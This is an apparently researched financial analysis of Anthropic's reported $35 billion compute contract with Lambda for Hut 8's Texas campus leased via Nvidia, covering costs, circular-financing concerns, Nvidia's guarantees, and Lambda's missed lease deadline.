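On 10 August, Hut 8 (2026) responded to Texas Governor Greg Abbott's directive on data centers with a statement affirming its commitment to responsible development. It had published its 2027 dates six days earlier, so they may not allow for any extra work the directive requires. Hut 8 does not seem to have lost either lease because of the directive. In its quarterly filing of 4 November, it still valued its AI leases at about $26.6 billion, the same total as in July, and it was still reporting progress on construction.

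## What Anthropic would get for $35 billion

If Hut 8 finishes the building and Lambda fills it with chips, Anthropic would be able to use about 350 megawatts of compute for six years, but it would not own the chips or the building. It would pay about $5.8 billion a year, of which only about a tenth would cover rent on the building. Most of the money would go towards the chips and the interest on whatever Lambda borrows to buy them.

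### The chain of contracts

The space passes from Hut 8 to Nvidia to Lambda, which fills it with chips and sells the compute to Anthropic. Anthropic would pay Lambda, which would use the income to pay Nvidia for the space and repay the lenders who financed the chips. Nvidia would pay Hut 8, which would pay its bondholders.

These are separate contracts, so trouble in one does not cancel the next. The evidence for each part of the chain also varies.

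| Part of the chain | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 leases the campus to a single tenant | Hut 8's announcements and filings | Documented |
| That tenant is Nvidia | The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources | Reported |
| Lambda pays Nvidia for the space | The Journal | Reported, amount unknown |
| Lambda buys Nvidia chips and installs them | News reports | Reported |
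| Lambda sells compute to Anthropic | Anthropic's filings | Documented |
| The lease that Lambda still needed in November was for Nvidia's space in Texas | Consistent with the filings and the press reports | Inferred |
| Anthropic's capacity would fill one of the campus's two phases | 350 megawatts is close to 352 | Inferred |

The most important missing number is how much Lambda would pay Nvidia for the space. Nvidia could charge the same rent it pays Hut 8, or add a margin. It could also charge less, since cheap space would help Lambda buy more of its chips. The calculations below use the rent Nvidia pays Hut 8 as a stand-in.

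One account differs on who buys the chips. Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* (2026) refers to "Nvidia-purchased chips", which would make Nvidia the equipment's owner as well as the tenant. This is probably a slip for "chips purchased from Nvidia", which is how The Energy Mag describes them. Lambda also normally buys its own chips. The law firm Davis Polk advised it on a credit facility that now totals $1 billion, and said in *Lambda $1 billion senior secured credit facility* that the proceeds would pay for GPUs, among other things. The entire facility would cover less than a tenth of the likely chip bill for the Anthropic contract.

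The timing of Hut 8's leases suggests that Anthropic would use the second phase, whose first hall is not due until the second quarter of 2028. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Strikes $35 Billion Cloud Deal as Nvidia Deepens AI Infrastructure Role* (2026) cites the Journal's sources as saying that Nvidia had secured the capacity from Hut 8 "several weeks" earlier. Hut 8 announced the second phase's lease six weeks before the Journal's story and the first phase's almost four months before it. This is thin evidence, because the sources may have been speaking loosely or thinking of the whole campus.

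### The price of the compute

Spread evenly over six years, $35 billion for 350 megawatts is about $16.7 million per megawatt a year. Computers drawing 350 megawatts around the clock use about 3.07 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so Anthropic would pay about $1.90 for each kilowatt-hour the computers used. Large industrial customers in Texas usually pay well under 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nearly all of the price therefore covers the equipment that turns electricity into compute, and the people and capital behind it.

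These figures assume that Anthropic makes equal payments and that Lambda provides all 350 megawatts throughout the contract. The per-kilowatt-hour figure also assumes that the computers always run at full load. At an average load of 80%, the price would rise to about $2.40 per kilowatt-hour, although Anthropic's total bill might not change if it pays for capacity rather than use.

In practice the halls will open in stages, and the effect on the price depends on how the contract counts the six years. Suppose the capacity arrives evenly over one year. If the contract ended six years after the first hall opened, Anthropic would get the equivalent of five and a half years of full capacity, and the full $35 billion would work out to about $18.2 million per megawatt a year. If each hall had its own six-year term, the price would stay at $16.7 million and the payments would stretch over seven years.

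A long contract can still cost less than short-term compute. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic warned that its more expensive short-term compute could reduce its operating margin in the near future, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026). If the Lambda price is fixed, it protects Anthropic while compute stays scarce, but Anthropic would be overpaying if new chips made compute much cheaper before the six years were over.

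### Where the money would go

Hut 8's rent for one phase averages about $655 million a year, or 11% of Anthropic's yearly payment. Because the rent rises every year, it averages less over the first six years of the lease, the period relevant here, at about $570 million a year, or 10% of the payment.

The other costs have to be estimated from general figures, since Lambda has not published a budget for the site.

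| Cost | Estimate per year | Share of Anthropic's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Building rent | $0.57 billion | 10% |
| Chips and servers | $2.0–2.9 billion | 35–50% |
| Interest on the chip loans | $0.6–0.9 billion | 10–15% |
| Electricity | $0.15–0.35 billion | 3–6% |
| Everything else, including profit | $1.1–2.5 billion | 19–42% |

The chip estimate uses the 2025 industry figure of $35 billion in chips per gigawatt, which could refer to either IT capacity or utility capacity. One phase of Beacon Point has 352 megawatts of IT capacity and 500 megawatts of utility capacity, so its chips would cost roughly $12 billion to $17.5 billion. The table spreads this cost over six years.

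The table's interest estimate assumes that Lambda borrows the full cost of the chips at 8% and repays it in equal instalments over six years. Lambda would probably have to pay a higher rate than the 6.129% on Hut 8's bond. The electricity estimate assumes a price of 5 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a total draw, including cooling, of 350 to 500 megawatts.

The last row has to cover the network that links the racks, data storage, technicians, repairs, insurance, taxes and anything Nvidia adds to the rent. Whatever remains is Lambda's profit. This could be a good business for Lambda, but the margin depends heavily on the price of chips. On the same assumptions, if the chips cost about $23 billion, then chips, rent, interest and electricity would use up Anthropic's whole payment. The chips could plausibly cost that much, because the industry figure is from 2025 and newer chips may cost more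 per megawatt. Lambda would do better if the chips could still earn money after six years, since the table treats them as worthless by then.

### How many chips 350 megawatts could run

Neither company has disclosed which Nvidia chips Lambda would install. For comparison, Anthropic's May 2026 agreement with SpaceX covers an existing site with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power, according to Octagon AI. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the server's power. At the same rate, 350 megawatts could run about 257,000 GPUs.

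The Texas site would probably hold fewer GPUs than the SpaceX agreement covers. Many of the SpaceX GPUs are from older generations, while Lambda would install its chips in late 2027 or 2028. Each new generation of Nvidia GPU has tended to be much faster and use more power.

A rack of Nvidia's GB200 generation holds 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts, so 350 megawatts could run roughly 210,000 GPUs. In March 2025 Nvidia announced a much denser rack, Rubin Ultra, for the second half of 2027. It was to hold 144 GPU packages and draw about 600 kilowatts, so 350 megawatts could run roughly 84,000 packages. Nvidia's plans may have changed since then.

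A reasonable estimate is therefore 80,000 to 210,000 GPUs, with the lower half of the range more likely if Lambda buys chips that are new at the time. These figures are ceilings, and the true number would be somewhat lower because storage and the network between racks also need power. A published number could also be misleading, because each Rubin Ultra package contains four large pieces of silicon and Nvidia counted each piece as a GPU when it announced the rack. Counted that way, the same 84,000 packages would be 336,000 GPUs.

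If payments were spread evenly over the contract, Anthropic would pay about $3.20 an hour per GPU for 210,000 GPUs, or about $7.90 for 84,000. The higher price would not necessarily be a worse deal, because it would buy a newer chip that does far more in an hour. The amount of text Claude can process per dollar is a more useful measure for Anthropic, and it depends on the chip generation as well as the number of chips.

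### A six-year contract in a 15-year building

Anthropic's contract would end with about nine years left on Nvidia's lease. Rent on one phase for those nine years would total about $6.4 billion, compared with $5.9 billion at the lease's average rate, because the later years are the most expensive. The total would be slightly lower if Lambda took several months to install the chips, since less of the lease would remain when Anthropic's six years ended.

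Covering that rent would require renewing with Anthropic or finding another customer. Under the reported structure, Nvidia owes the rent to Hut 8. The Energy Mag noted that the companies have not disclosed how they divide the risk after Anthropic's contract expires. That division depends mainly on the length of Lambda's sublease. If the sublease lasted six years, Nvidia would get the space back and have to fill it. Under a 15-year sublease, Lambda would still owe Nvidia rent, and Nvidia would have to cover it only if Lambda failed. Nvidia carries much of the risk either way, because a startup with no customer for a building this size might well fail.

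Hut 8 is well protected until the early 2040s, as long as Nvidia pays. Anthropic has no reported obligation beyond its six years and could then move to a site with newer chips. But it may have no right to stay, and if so it would have to bid against other customers for capacity its products depend on.

The leftover rent is a limited risk because rent is a small part of the price of compute. In the seventh year, rent on the phase would be about $630 million. If the old chips by then earned 80% less than Anthropic had been paying, they would still bring in almost $1.2 billion a year, enough for the rent and the electricity, with a little left for staff and repairs. The owner would lose money only if the value of old chips fell further or many of them stood idle. The owner could also replace the chips, but that would require a new investment of many billions of dollars and, most likely, a new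 long-term customer to borrow against.

### The terms that remain unknown

A contract for compute on this scale normally sets out when the supplier must deliver each block of capacity, how payments increase over time, how reliably the machines must run, and what happens if the supplier falls short. These terms vary considerably across Anthropic's other contracts.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months while the capacity was growing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the passage of SpaceX's filing that Willison (2026) quoted. Anthropic can cancel its Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract divides the capacity into blocks, and Anthropic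 can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered. Sean reported that Anthropic has to make up the difference if it spends less than an agreed minimum with Google or Amazon.

The Lambda contract evidently includes at least one deadline, since Anthropic gained the right to cancel when Lambda missed it. The public does not know the schedule for the individual halls, whether Anthropic could cancel a single late hall and keep the rest, or whether Anthropic has promised to pay for capacity it does not use.

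The required uptime, the share of the time that the machines must be available, is also unknown. A promise of 99% would allow about 88 hours of downtime a year, worth about $58 million at the average price. Suppliers often compensate customers for excess downtime with service credits, which reduce a later bill. The definition of uptime matters as much as the percentage, because thousands of GPUs work on the same calculation in a large training run, and one failed machine can stop all of them. If uptime is measured separately for each machine, it could be excellent even while Anthropic's training run was stopped.

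Neither company has said whether Anthropic would pay anything in advance. An advance payment could be the most valuable term of the deal for Lambda. A 10% advance, or $3.5 billion, would cover 20% to 30% of the estimated chip bill. Anthropic would then be lending money to its supplier, and could lose some of it if Lambda never delivered.

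## Nvidia as investor, chip supplier and leaseholder

Nvidia has a financial interest in almost every part of the Texas deal. It owns shares in both Lambda and Anthropic, sells Lambda its chips, reportedly holds the lease on the building, and rents computing from Lambda for its own use. Critics call such arrangements circular financing because Nvidia is helping its customers buy from it, but Nvidia rejects the term.

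### Five roles in one deal

| Nvidia's role | Date | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder in Lambda | February 2025 | Part of a $480 million funding round | Press reports |
| Customer of Lambda | Reported in September 2025 | $1.5 billion for 18,000 chips over four years | The Information |
| Shareholder in Anthropic | Agreed in November 2025 | Up to $10 billion | Joint announcement with Anthropic and Microsoft |
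| Tenant of the building | May and July 2026 | $19.6 billion over 15 years | The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources |
| Seller of the chips | Probably 2027 and 2028 | Up to about $12–17.5 billion | Estimate from industry costs |

Lambda's two funding rounds of 2025 raised about $2 billion from many investors, so Nvidia's stake probably cost it a few hundred million dollars at most. The $10 billion it pledged to invest in Anthropic is much larger. When that investment was announced, Anthropic also agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia chips, which supports Nvidia's chip sales. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had put nearly $50 billion into "Frontier AI Labs", the developers of the most advanced models, according to Ehsan. That figure covers several companies, so it does not show how much of the $10 billion Anthropic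 had received by then.

The rental from Lambda is the strangest of the five roles, since Nvidia is paying to use chips it made and sold. Finviz, a financial data site, also puts the deal at $1.5 billion. Over four years, that comes to about $2.40 an hour per chip, an ordinary price for Nvidia chips in 2025. Nvidia needs computing for its own research, so it may simply have wanted the capacity. But the contract also gave Lambda a reliable income to borrow against, and Nvidia has since become Lambda's largest customer.

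Nvidia's accounts strengthen the case that it is Hut 8's tenant. In its report for the quarter ending 26 July 2026, Nvidia listed about $20 billion of data center leases that it expected to pass on to third parties. They last about 15 years and begin in Nvidia's fiscal years 2028 and 2029, which run from early 2027 to early 2029. The Beacon Point leases also last 15 years, total $19.6 billion, and should begin in the third quarter of 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. Nvidia expected to pay about $1 billion in each of three successive years and $17 billion after that, which fits Hut 8's starting rent of a little over $1 billion a year for the whole campus.

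Nvidia did not name the landlord, but it is very likely Hut 8's tenant, because the leases it disclosed match Hut 8's in length, total value and timing.

Nvidia wrote that it expected to "reassign" these leases, which may differ from the sublease that press reports imply. Under an assignment, unlike a sublease, Lambda would become the tenant and pay Hut 8 directly. The original tenant usually remains liable after an assignment unless the landlord releases it. Hut 8 relied on having a tenant rated AA− or higher to sell its bonds, so it is unlikely to release Nvidia and leave Lambda, a startup, solely liable.

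### What Nvidia gains and risks by holding the lease

Nvidia's simplest gain is from chip sales, since Lambda needs the space before it can install chips there. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products. If Lambda spent $12 billion on Nvidia hardware for one phase of the campus, Nvidia would make about $9 billion before operating expenses and tax. Nvidia's rent on that phase would be $9.8 billion over 15 years, so one sale could cover most of it even if Lambda never paid Nvidia rent. The true profit would be smaller, because part of the budget would go to server makers and other suppliers. But someone may buy a new set of chips when the first wears out, with most of the lease still to run.

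The lease also keeps a large site away from Nvidia's competitors, because a tenant can normally decide whose equipment goes into its space. AMD, which makes rival chips, has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covering 8 gigawatts of computing, Ehsan reports. AMD will need powered buildings too.

Nvidia can also influence which cloud companies grow. About half of its revenue in the July quarter came from the largest cloud companies, a category it calls hyperscale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips, so Nvidia has good reason to want other large buyers. By offering Lambda the Texas space, it can turn a small cloud company into a major one that depends on its hardware.

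Neither Nvidia nor Lambda has disclosed what Lambda must promise in return for the space. Nvidia's agreement to support an OpenAI data center in Ohio gives an idea of what it can ask for. In exchange for guaranteeing part of the rent and power payments, it secured a promise that the site would host only Nvidia's AI infrastructure, with limited exceptions.

Nvidia's potential losses depend on which company stops paying. If Lambda failed while Anthropic still wanted the computing, another operator could take over the chips and receive Anthropic's payments. Nvidia might lose some rent during the handover, along with its investment in Lambda. If Anthropic stopped paying, Lambda would probably be unable to pay Nvidia. Nvidia would then have to cover rent averaging $655 million a year on the phase until it found a new occupant, and its Anthropic shares would presumably lose value at the same time.

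In both cases, Nvidia would already have been paid for the chips. Lambda's lenders for the chips would face the larger loss, unless Nvidia had also guaranteed their loans, and no source reports such a guarantee for the Texas deal. A more immediate risk is that Lambda, which has already missed a deadline in its contract with Anthropic, never takes the space. Nvidia would then need another occupant before the first hall is ready.

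### Nvidia's support for other neoclouds

The Texas lease is one of several ways Nvidia uses its financial strength to support customers. In July 2026 it began offering neoclouds credit support in return for a share of their revenue, but later paused some of those deals, according to *Anthropic signs a $35B cloud deal with Lambda* (Drecksler, 2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's story.

According to SemiAnalysis (2026), a chip research firm, Nvidia provides this support by promising to pay for some of a neocloud's capacity, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue. Suppose a neocloud expects to rent out its chips for $100 million a year, and Nvidia guarantees $60 million. If other customers pay only $40 million, Nvidia pays the missing $20 million and can use the idle chips. If they pay the full $100 million, Nvidia owes nothing and collects a share of the $40 million above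 the minimum. Lenders can then treat the $60 million as nearly certain, whatever they think of the neocloud.

The agreements in Nvidia's July-quarter report allow the neocloud to stop supplying Nvidia and sell the capacity to other customers at a higher price, which also reduces what Nvidia owes. The report describes four kinds of commitment.

| Commitment at July 2026 | Maximum | When Nvidia pays |
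|---|---|---|
| Capacity from neoclouds | $36 billion | If nobody else rents the capacity |
| 15-year leases meant for third parties | $20 billion | Once the buildings are ready, unless a third party pays |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' leases | $3.5 billion | If the neocloud defaults |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio site | $105 billion | If the tenant defaults, from fiscal 2029 at the earliest |

These add up to $164.5 billion. *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'* (Dina, 2026) summarises The Information's estimate that Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk. The $164.5 billion matches the main part of that estimate, and the rest is more than $7 billion of direct investment in AI cloud companies. The $170 billion figure exaggerates Nvidia's support for neoclouds because almost two-thirds of the $164.5 billion is for OpenAI, which develops AI models. Without the Ohio guarantees,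 the total was $59.5 billion, and the Texas leases apparently made up a third of it.

In August Nvidia announced a larger plan to raise money from other investors. Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR are to help raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, Ehsan reports. Nvidia wrote in an essay on the plan that it might support the resale value of the chips in some projects, for up to 25% of an opportunity. The newsletter writer sanj2f3, in *Nvidia (NVDA)*, explains this as a promise to buy the equipment at the end of the financing period at a price agreed at the start. If Nvidia gave the maximum support on all $500 billion, it would be promising $125 billion, but it has said it will decide project by project, so the real figure should be lower.

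Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, was the plan's main public advocate. In August he promised "disciplined risk exposure" (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, attributed the resignation to personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct, and said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Jones did not mention customer financing as a reason.

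Kress said in November that Nvidia would remain selective about future financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). She had also defended the policy in August, so her appointment does not suggest a change of course. Nvidia's guarantees had just grown from $108.5 billion to $118 billion in one quarter. The Ohio site still accounted for $105 billion, so all other guarantees had risen from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Nvidia may have been turning down many requests, but it was still expanding its guarantees quickly.

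The $118 billion does not appear to include the Texas building. Nvidia reports its guarantees of other companies' leases separately from the leases it signs itself, although both help weaker companies obtain space.

### What counts as circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier helps customers buy its products by funding them or taking on some of their risk, such as through a guarantee. A shared investor or a long-term contract does not by itself make a deal circular.

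Suppose a chipmaker invests $100 million in a cloud company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker can report $100 million of sales, but no outside money has come in, and it has in effect exchanged chips for shares. The exchange may be a good one if the cloud company finds customers, because the shares will gain value. If the cloud company finds none, the chipmaker has given its chips away, and its sales figures overstated demand.

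Ordinary supplier credit, in which the chipmaker delivers chips and lets the cloud company pay later, also puts the supplier's money at risk. But the cloud company owes a fixed sum, which the chipmaker records as an asset and must write down if payment becomes doubtful. By contrast, a company never has to repay an investment in its shares, and most of the risk in a guarantee appears only in the notes to the guarantor's accounts until somebody defaults. Even so, supplier credit can lead to heavy losses. Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent heavily to young phone companies in the late 1990s, and lost both the loans and the customers when those companies failed.

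Nvidia's rental from Lambda is circular because Lambda spends much of its money on Nvidia chips, so some of the rent can return to Nvidia. An investor can be a customer without this happening. If a pension fund owned Anthropic shares and paid for its staff to use Claude, the money would not return to the fund, because Anthropic buys nothing from it.

By this definition, the Texas deal involves circular financing. Nvidia has reportedly taken on 15 years of rent for a building where Lambda, which it partly owns, would install Nvidia chips. Nvidia also owns part of Anthropic, the final customer. Whether that is a problem depends on who ends up paying for the chips.

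### Whose money pays for the chips

Lambda would probably borrow most of the money for the chips and repay it from Anthropic's payments, so Nvidia's cash would cover little of the purchase unless Nvidia invested much more in Lambda.

Anthropic gets most of its money from people and companies that pay to use Claude. At its third-quarter pace, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year, and the Lambda contract would use about $5.8 billion of that, or 9%. Revenue covered about 97% of Anthropic's operating costs in the quarter, and money it had raised covered the rest. Nvidia's investment of up to $10 billion was at most 7% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised before its IPO. On those proportions, only a tiny part of each payment to Lambda would have come from Nvidia.

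Anthropic does not keep Nvidia's money in a separate account, so nobody can trace individual dollars. But even if Anthropic spent all $10 billion from Nvidia on the Lambda contract, it would still need about $25 billion more, most of which would have to come from Claude's customers or other investors.

Some of those customers are startups that pay for Claude with investors' money, and Nvidia has invested in many AI startups. Nvidia's money therefore makes up a slightly larger share than calculated, but it seems unlikely to become a large part of a $68 billion business.

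Nvidia's credit matters far more to the deal than its cash, because Hut 8 borrowed against Nvidia's lease. Nvidia is making the sale possible, but Claude's customers are expected to pay for most of it.

### The critics' case and Nvidia's answers

Critics worry that Nvidia is creating demand for its own products. Ehsan describes a chain in which Nvidia sells chips to Lambda, Anthropic's contract pays the debt on those chips, and Nvidia owns shares in both companies. Nvidia's management acknowledged in August that "some will call this circular financing" and added, "We see it differently." Kress argued that Nvidia's investments should be judged by the strength of its partners' demand and the business they bring, according to Fortune (2026).

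In Anthropic's case, the evidence favours Nvidia. Anthropic has been paying extra for computing at short notice, which suggests it needs the capacity. Even Neil Campling, a strategist Ehsan cites for the case against the deal, called Anthropic's demand for compute "infinite for the time being". The worry is more serious for neoclouds that have Nvidia's backing but no customer as large as Anthropic.

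Firmus, an Australian neocloud in which Nvidia had already invested, withdrew its stock market listing in October after failing to win over global investors. It had hoped to raise as much as $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. Nvidia was then reportedly discussing a further investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, Dina wrote.

Firmus is better evidence for the critics than the Texas deal. If Nvidia provides money after independent investors have refused, its chip sales are no longer a reliable sign of what those investors think the business is worth. A milder explanation is that Nvidia might be getting a better price. John Pearce, who runs investments at a large Australian pension fund, said that Firmus had a compelling story and objected only to its valuation.

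Critics also question the chips' value as security for loans. Lenders can seize the chips if a neocloud defaults, but old chips may be worth much less than the debt. Nvidia replies that its chips are "fungible", meaning that one customer can easily replace another, and that software updates keep them useful. This is a good answer if a single customer fails, because other AI developers would want the space and the machines if Anthropic left Texas while computing was still scarce. It is a weaker answer if demand falls generally, because many owners would then be trying to rent out or sell the same chips at once.

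The broadest criticism is that financial ties between so many companies could spread one failure to the rest. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, argued that Nvidia's August plan would connect chipmakers, neoclouds, utilities, private lenders and governments through the same assumptions about AI demand. It warned that a failure in one part "may no longer stay contained". Kress's answer is that "our risk is limited".

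### How Nvidia's exposure compares with its profits

Kress's claim is true of the Texas building. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October. The base rent on both leases totals $19.6 billion over 15 years, or about four weeks of profit at that rate. In the same quarter Nvidia spent $28.1 billion on share buybacks and dividends, more than the entire base rent. Profit is not the same as cash flow, but only an enormous gap between the two would change this conclusion.

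Nvidia's total support for customers is a heavier burden. If its other commitments stayed at their July level, the larger guarantees would bring the total to about $174 billion, or eight months of profit. Nvidia would not have to pay all of that at once, because the Ohio guarantees take effect in phases, decline over each 20-year lease and end early if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating. Nvidia had made no guarantee payments by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), but this is only mildly reassuring because the largest guarantees have not started yet.

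Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion, about two years of profit, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). In April it had about $80.5 billion in cash and short-term investments (Network World, *Nvidia’s next move?*). So it depends on future profits to meet its commitments, as most fast-growing manufacturers do.

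Those profits could fall just when Nvidia needed them. Kress expected AI labs to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year. In a severe AI downturn, the labs would buy fewer chips, neoclouds would ask Nvidia to honour its guarantees, and Nvidia would still owe suppliers for parts it had ordered. Its $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips would also lose value. Nvidia could easily absorb the failure of Lambda, and probably of several neoclouds at once. An industry-wide slump would be much harder to withstand, and comparing today's commitments with today's profits cannot show how Nvidia would fare in one.

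## Whether the contract binds: the missed deadline and the right to cancel

Lambda missed a deadline, so Anthropic is free to cancel the contract, which for now appears to bind only Lambda. On 10 November Anthropic said it did not currently intend to cancel, and by 6 December there was no news of a cancellation, a new deadline or a signed lease.

### Three kinds of commitment

Anthropic's contract with Amazon is a take-or-pay commitment. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036, according to Sean. If it spent only $90 billion, it would owe Amazon the other $20 billion.

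A conditional commitment takes effect or continues only if a stated event happens, such as the supplier obtaining a loan. The buyer cannot leave just because it has changed its mind, but the supplier has no sale if the event never happens.

Once a customer has the right to cancel a contract, it can leave even if the supplier does everything else right.

The Lambda contract has moved from the second kind to the third. It may also include a take-or-pay commitment that takes effect once the machines are running, but neither company has disclosed one.

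| Date | What was publicly known | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Anthropic had signed, according to an unnamed source | Unclear, since press reports mentioned no conditions |
| 2 November | $34.9 billion would end if Lambda did not secure its lease | Conditional |
| 10 November | A deadline had passed and Anthropic could cancel | Anthropic may end it |
| 6 December | No reported change | Anthropic may end it |

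The contract was probably conditional from the start, although readers in August could not have known that. The Reuters story that CNA carried described a signed deal. Turner wrote that a source had asked for anonymity because "the discussions are private", which might mean the companies were still negotiating some terms, or might just be a stock phrase.

### What Anthropic disclosed in November

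Anthropic filed the first amendment to its prospectus on 2 November. It contained a condition that, in Cape Fear Advisors' summary, $34.9 billion of what Anthropic had promised Lambda "ends" without a lease on the building. On 10 November, 金融界 reported in Chinese, Anthropic added that Lambda had missed an agreed deadline and that the contract allowed Anthropic to cancel, but that it had no intention of doing so "at present".

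If Lambda fails to get a lease, the commitment ends automatically in the first account, while in the second Anthropic chooses whether to end it. The second is probably closer to the contract's actual terms, because the contract survived the missed deadline, and "ends" in the first was probably shorthand for "can be ended". The other possibility is that Anthropic agreed to continue a contract that would otherwise have lapsed.

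Lambda probably missed the deadline in the first days of November. Rijo noted that the accounts in the first amendment covered events up to 2 November, so Anthropic would have been expected to mention a large contract there if it had already gained the right to cancel it. Anthropic did not mention that right until eight days later.

Anthropic may still have promised Lambda something beyond the $34.9 billion, but any such promise is probably small. Lambda's backlog grew by about $35 billion between June and September, which leaves almost no room for a second large order from Anthropic that summer. The $15 billion backlog Lambda already had in June could include an older order from Anthropic, though no outlet has reported one.

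### Whether Lambda missed a lease or a building deadline

The analyst Nick Patience says Lambda missed a deadline for its lease. That is much more plausible than the report in 金融界 that Lambda failed to finish the data center in time.

A lease deadline in November 2026 matches the condition that Anthropic disclosed on 2 November. A construction deadline that month would have made no sense. Before the Anthropic deal became public, Hut 8 had announced that it would hand over the first hall in the third quarter of 2027, at least eight months later.

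金融界 took its report from another Chinese site, 观点网, and included a notice asking readers to verify the contents before using them. The mistake may have arisen when a phrase in the English filing about securing a data center became one about building it in the Chinese article, but this is a guess. The evidence for a lease is strong without this explanation, although it rests on paraphrases of the filings.

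A lease deadline so far ahead of the opening also makes sense for Anthropic. If Lambda could not find space, Anthropic would want to know by late 2026, while it still had time to arrange other capacity for late 2027 or 2028.

### How Lambda could lack a lease on a building Nvidia had rented

Nvidia's lease with Hut 8 lets Nvidia use the building but gives Lambda no right to move in, even though Nvidia sells to Lambda and owns some of its shares. Lambda would need a sublease from Nvidia or a transfer of Nvidia's lease. Commercial leases often require the landlord's consent to either, so Hut 8 might also have to approve.

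No company has published a sublease or confirmed that Lambda was seeking one. Lambda's search for a sublease is an inference from a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia held the lease and Lambda would pay Nvidia for the space, and from Anthropic's later disclosure that Lambda still needed a lease. Lambda could have been looking for a different building, but the August reports linked the $35 billion to the Texas site.

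The companies have not explained the delay. Lambda and Nvidia may have disagreed over the length of the sublease. That length would determine which of them carried the risk on roughly $6.4 billion of rent due after Anthropic's contract expired.

Nvidia may also have become more cautious. It paused its revenue-sharing program for neoclouds in late August because of internal antitrust concerns, according to The Next Web. Choosing which cloud companies get scarce buildings could raise similar concerns, but nobody has reported that they held up the Texas sublease.

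Financing is another possible cause. Nvidia would want to know that Lambda could pay for the chips before giving it the space, and Lambda's lenders would want to know that it had somewhere to put them before lending. Both would want a firm commitment from Anthropic, but Anthropic had made its commitment depend on the lease. Companies often solve this by signing all the agreements on the same day, but then one unfinished negotiation can delay the rest.

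### What each company gains or loses

| Company | If Anthropic keeps the contract | If it renegotiates | If it cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gets about 350 megawatts, probably from late 2027 at the earliest | Might get a lower price or more protection against delays | Owes Lambda nothing for Texas, but has to find other capacity |
| Lambda | Keeps about 70% of its backlog, but still needs the lease and the loans | Could get a firmer contract, probably with less profit | Has about $15 billion of backlog left |
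| Nvidia | Gets an occupant and a large chip order | Might have to accept less rent from Lambda | Has to find another occupant |
| Hut 8 | Receives rent from its tenant | Receives the same rent | Receives the same rent |

Lambda has by far the most to lose. Investors who had agreed to a $14.5 billion valuation because of a $50 billion backlog would probably want to reconsider if most of that backlog disappeared. If Lambda has not yet ordered the chips or borrowed to pay for them, its immediate losses might be small, and it would mainly lose future income.

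Even if Anthropic never uses its right to cancel, that right is a problem for Lambda, which borrows against its customers' promises. A promise that the customer can withdraw at any time is poor security for a loan. In August, Lambda closed a $926 million loan for chips serving a "committed customer deployment with an investment-grade offtaker", according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the banks. An offtaker is a customer that has agreed in advance to buy what a project produces. The Texas chips could cost $12 billion to $17.5 billion, or 13 to 19 times as much as that loan. Before lending anything close to that much, banks would probably insist that Anthropic give up its right to cancel over the missed deadline, or at least agree to a new date.

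Anthropic would lose less, but replacing the capacity could be expensive. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that covers a site of more than 300 megawatts. If the fee covered only 300 megawatts, that would be about $50 million per megawatt a year, three times Lambda's average price of $16.7 million. The true difference may be smaller, because the SpaceX contract could include capacity elsewhere. SpaceX's capacity is also available now, at least a year before Lambda's would open.

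Anthropic's supply from SpaceX is also uncertain, because either company can end their two agreements on 90 days' notice. The agreements are together worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the first could end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. Anthropic therefore has good reason to keep every long-term source, even an unreliable one, since it could lose a large part of its short-term compute months before the Texas site opened.

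If Anthropic still wants the capacity, renegotiating would suit it best. It could give Lambda more time in return for concessions such as a lower price, compensation for data halls delivered late, or the right to cancel undelivered capacity block by block, which it already has with Microsoft. Lambda would find it hard to refuse. But if Anthropic pushed the price too low, Lambda might lose money on the contract and fail partway through it, because the rent and the interest on the chips would stay the same.

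For Nvidia, the result depends on how quickly someone else takes the space. Nvidia has at least until the third quarter of 2027, when the first hall is due. Other neoclouds need powered buildings, and Anthropic itself might take the space, since its Anthropic Direct program leases chips and puts them in dedicated data centers. In that case Nvidia could still sell the chips, Anthropic would still get computing in Texas, and only Lambda would lose its place in the deal. No source reports that Anthropic and Nvidia have discussed this.

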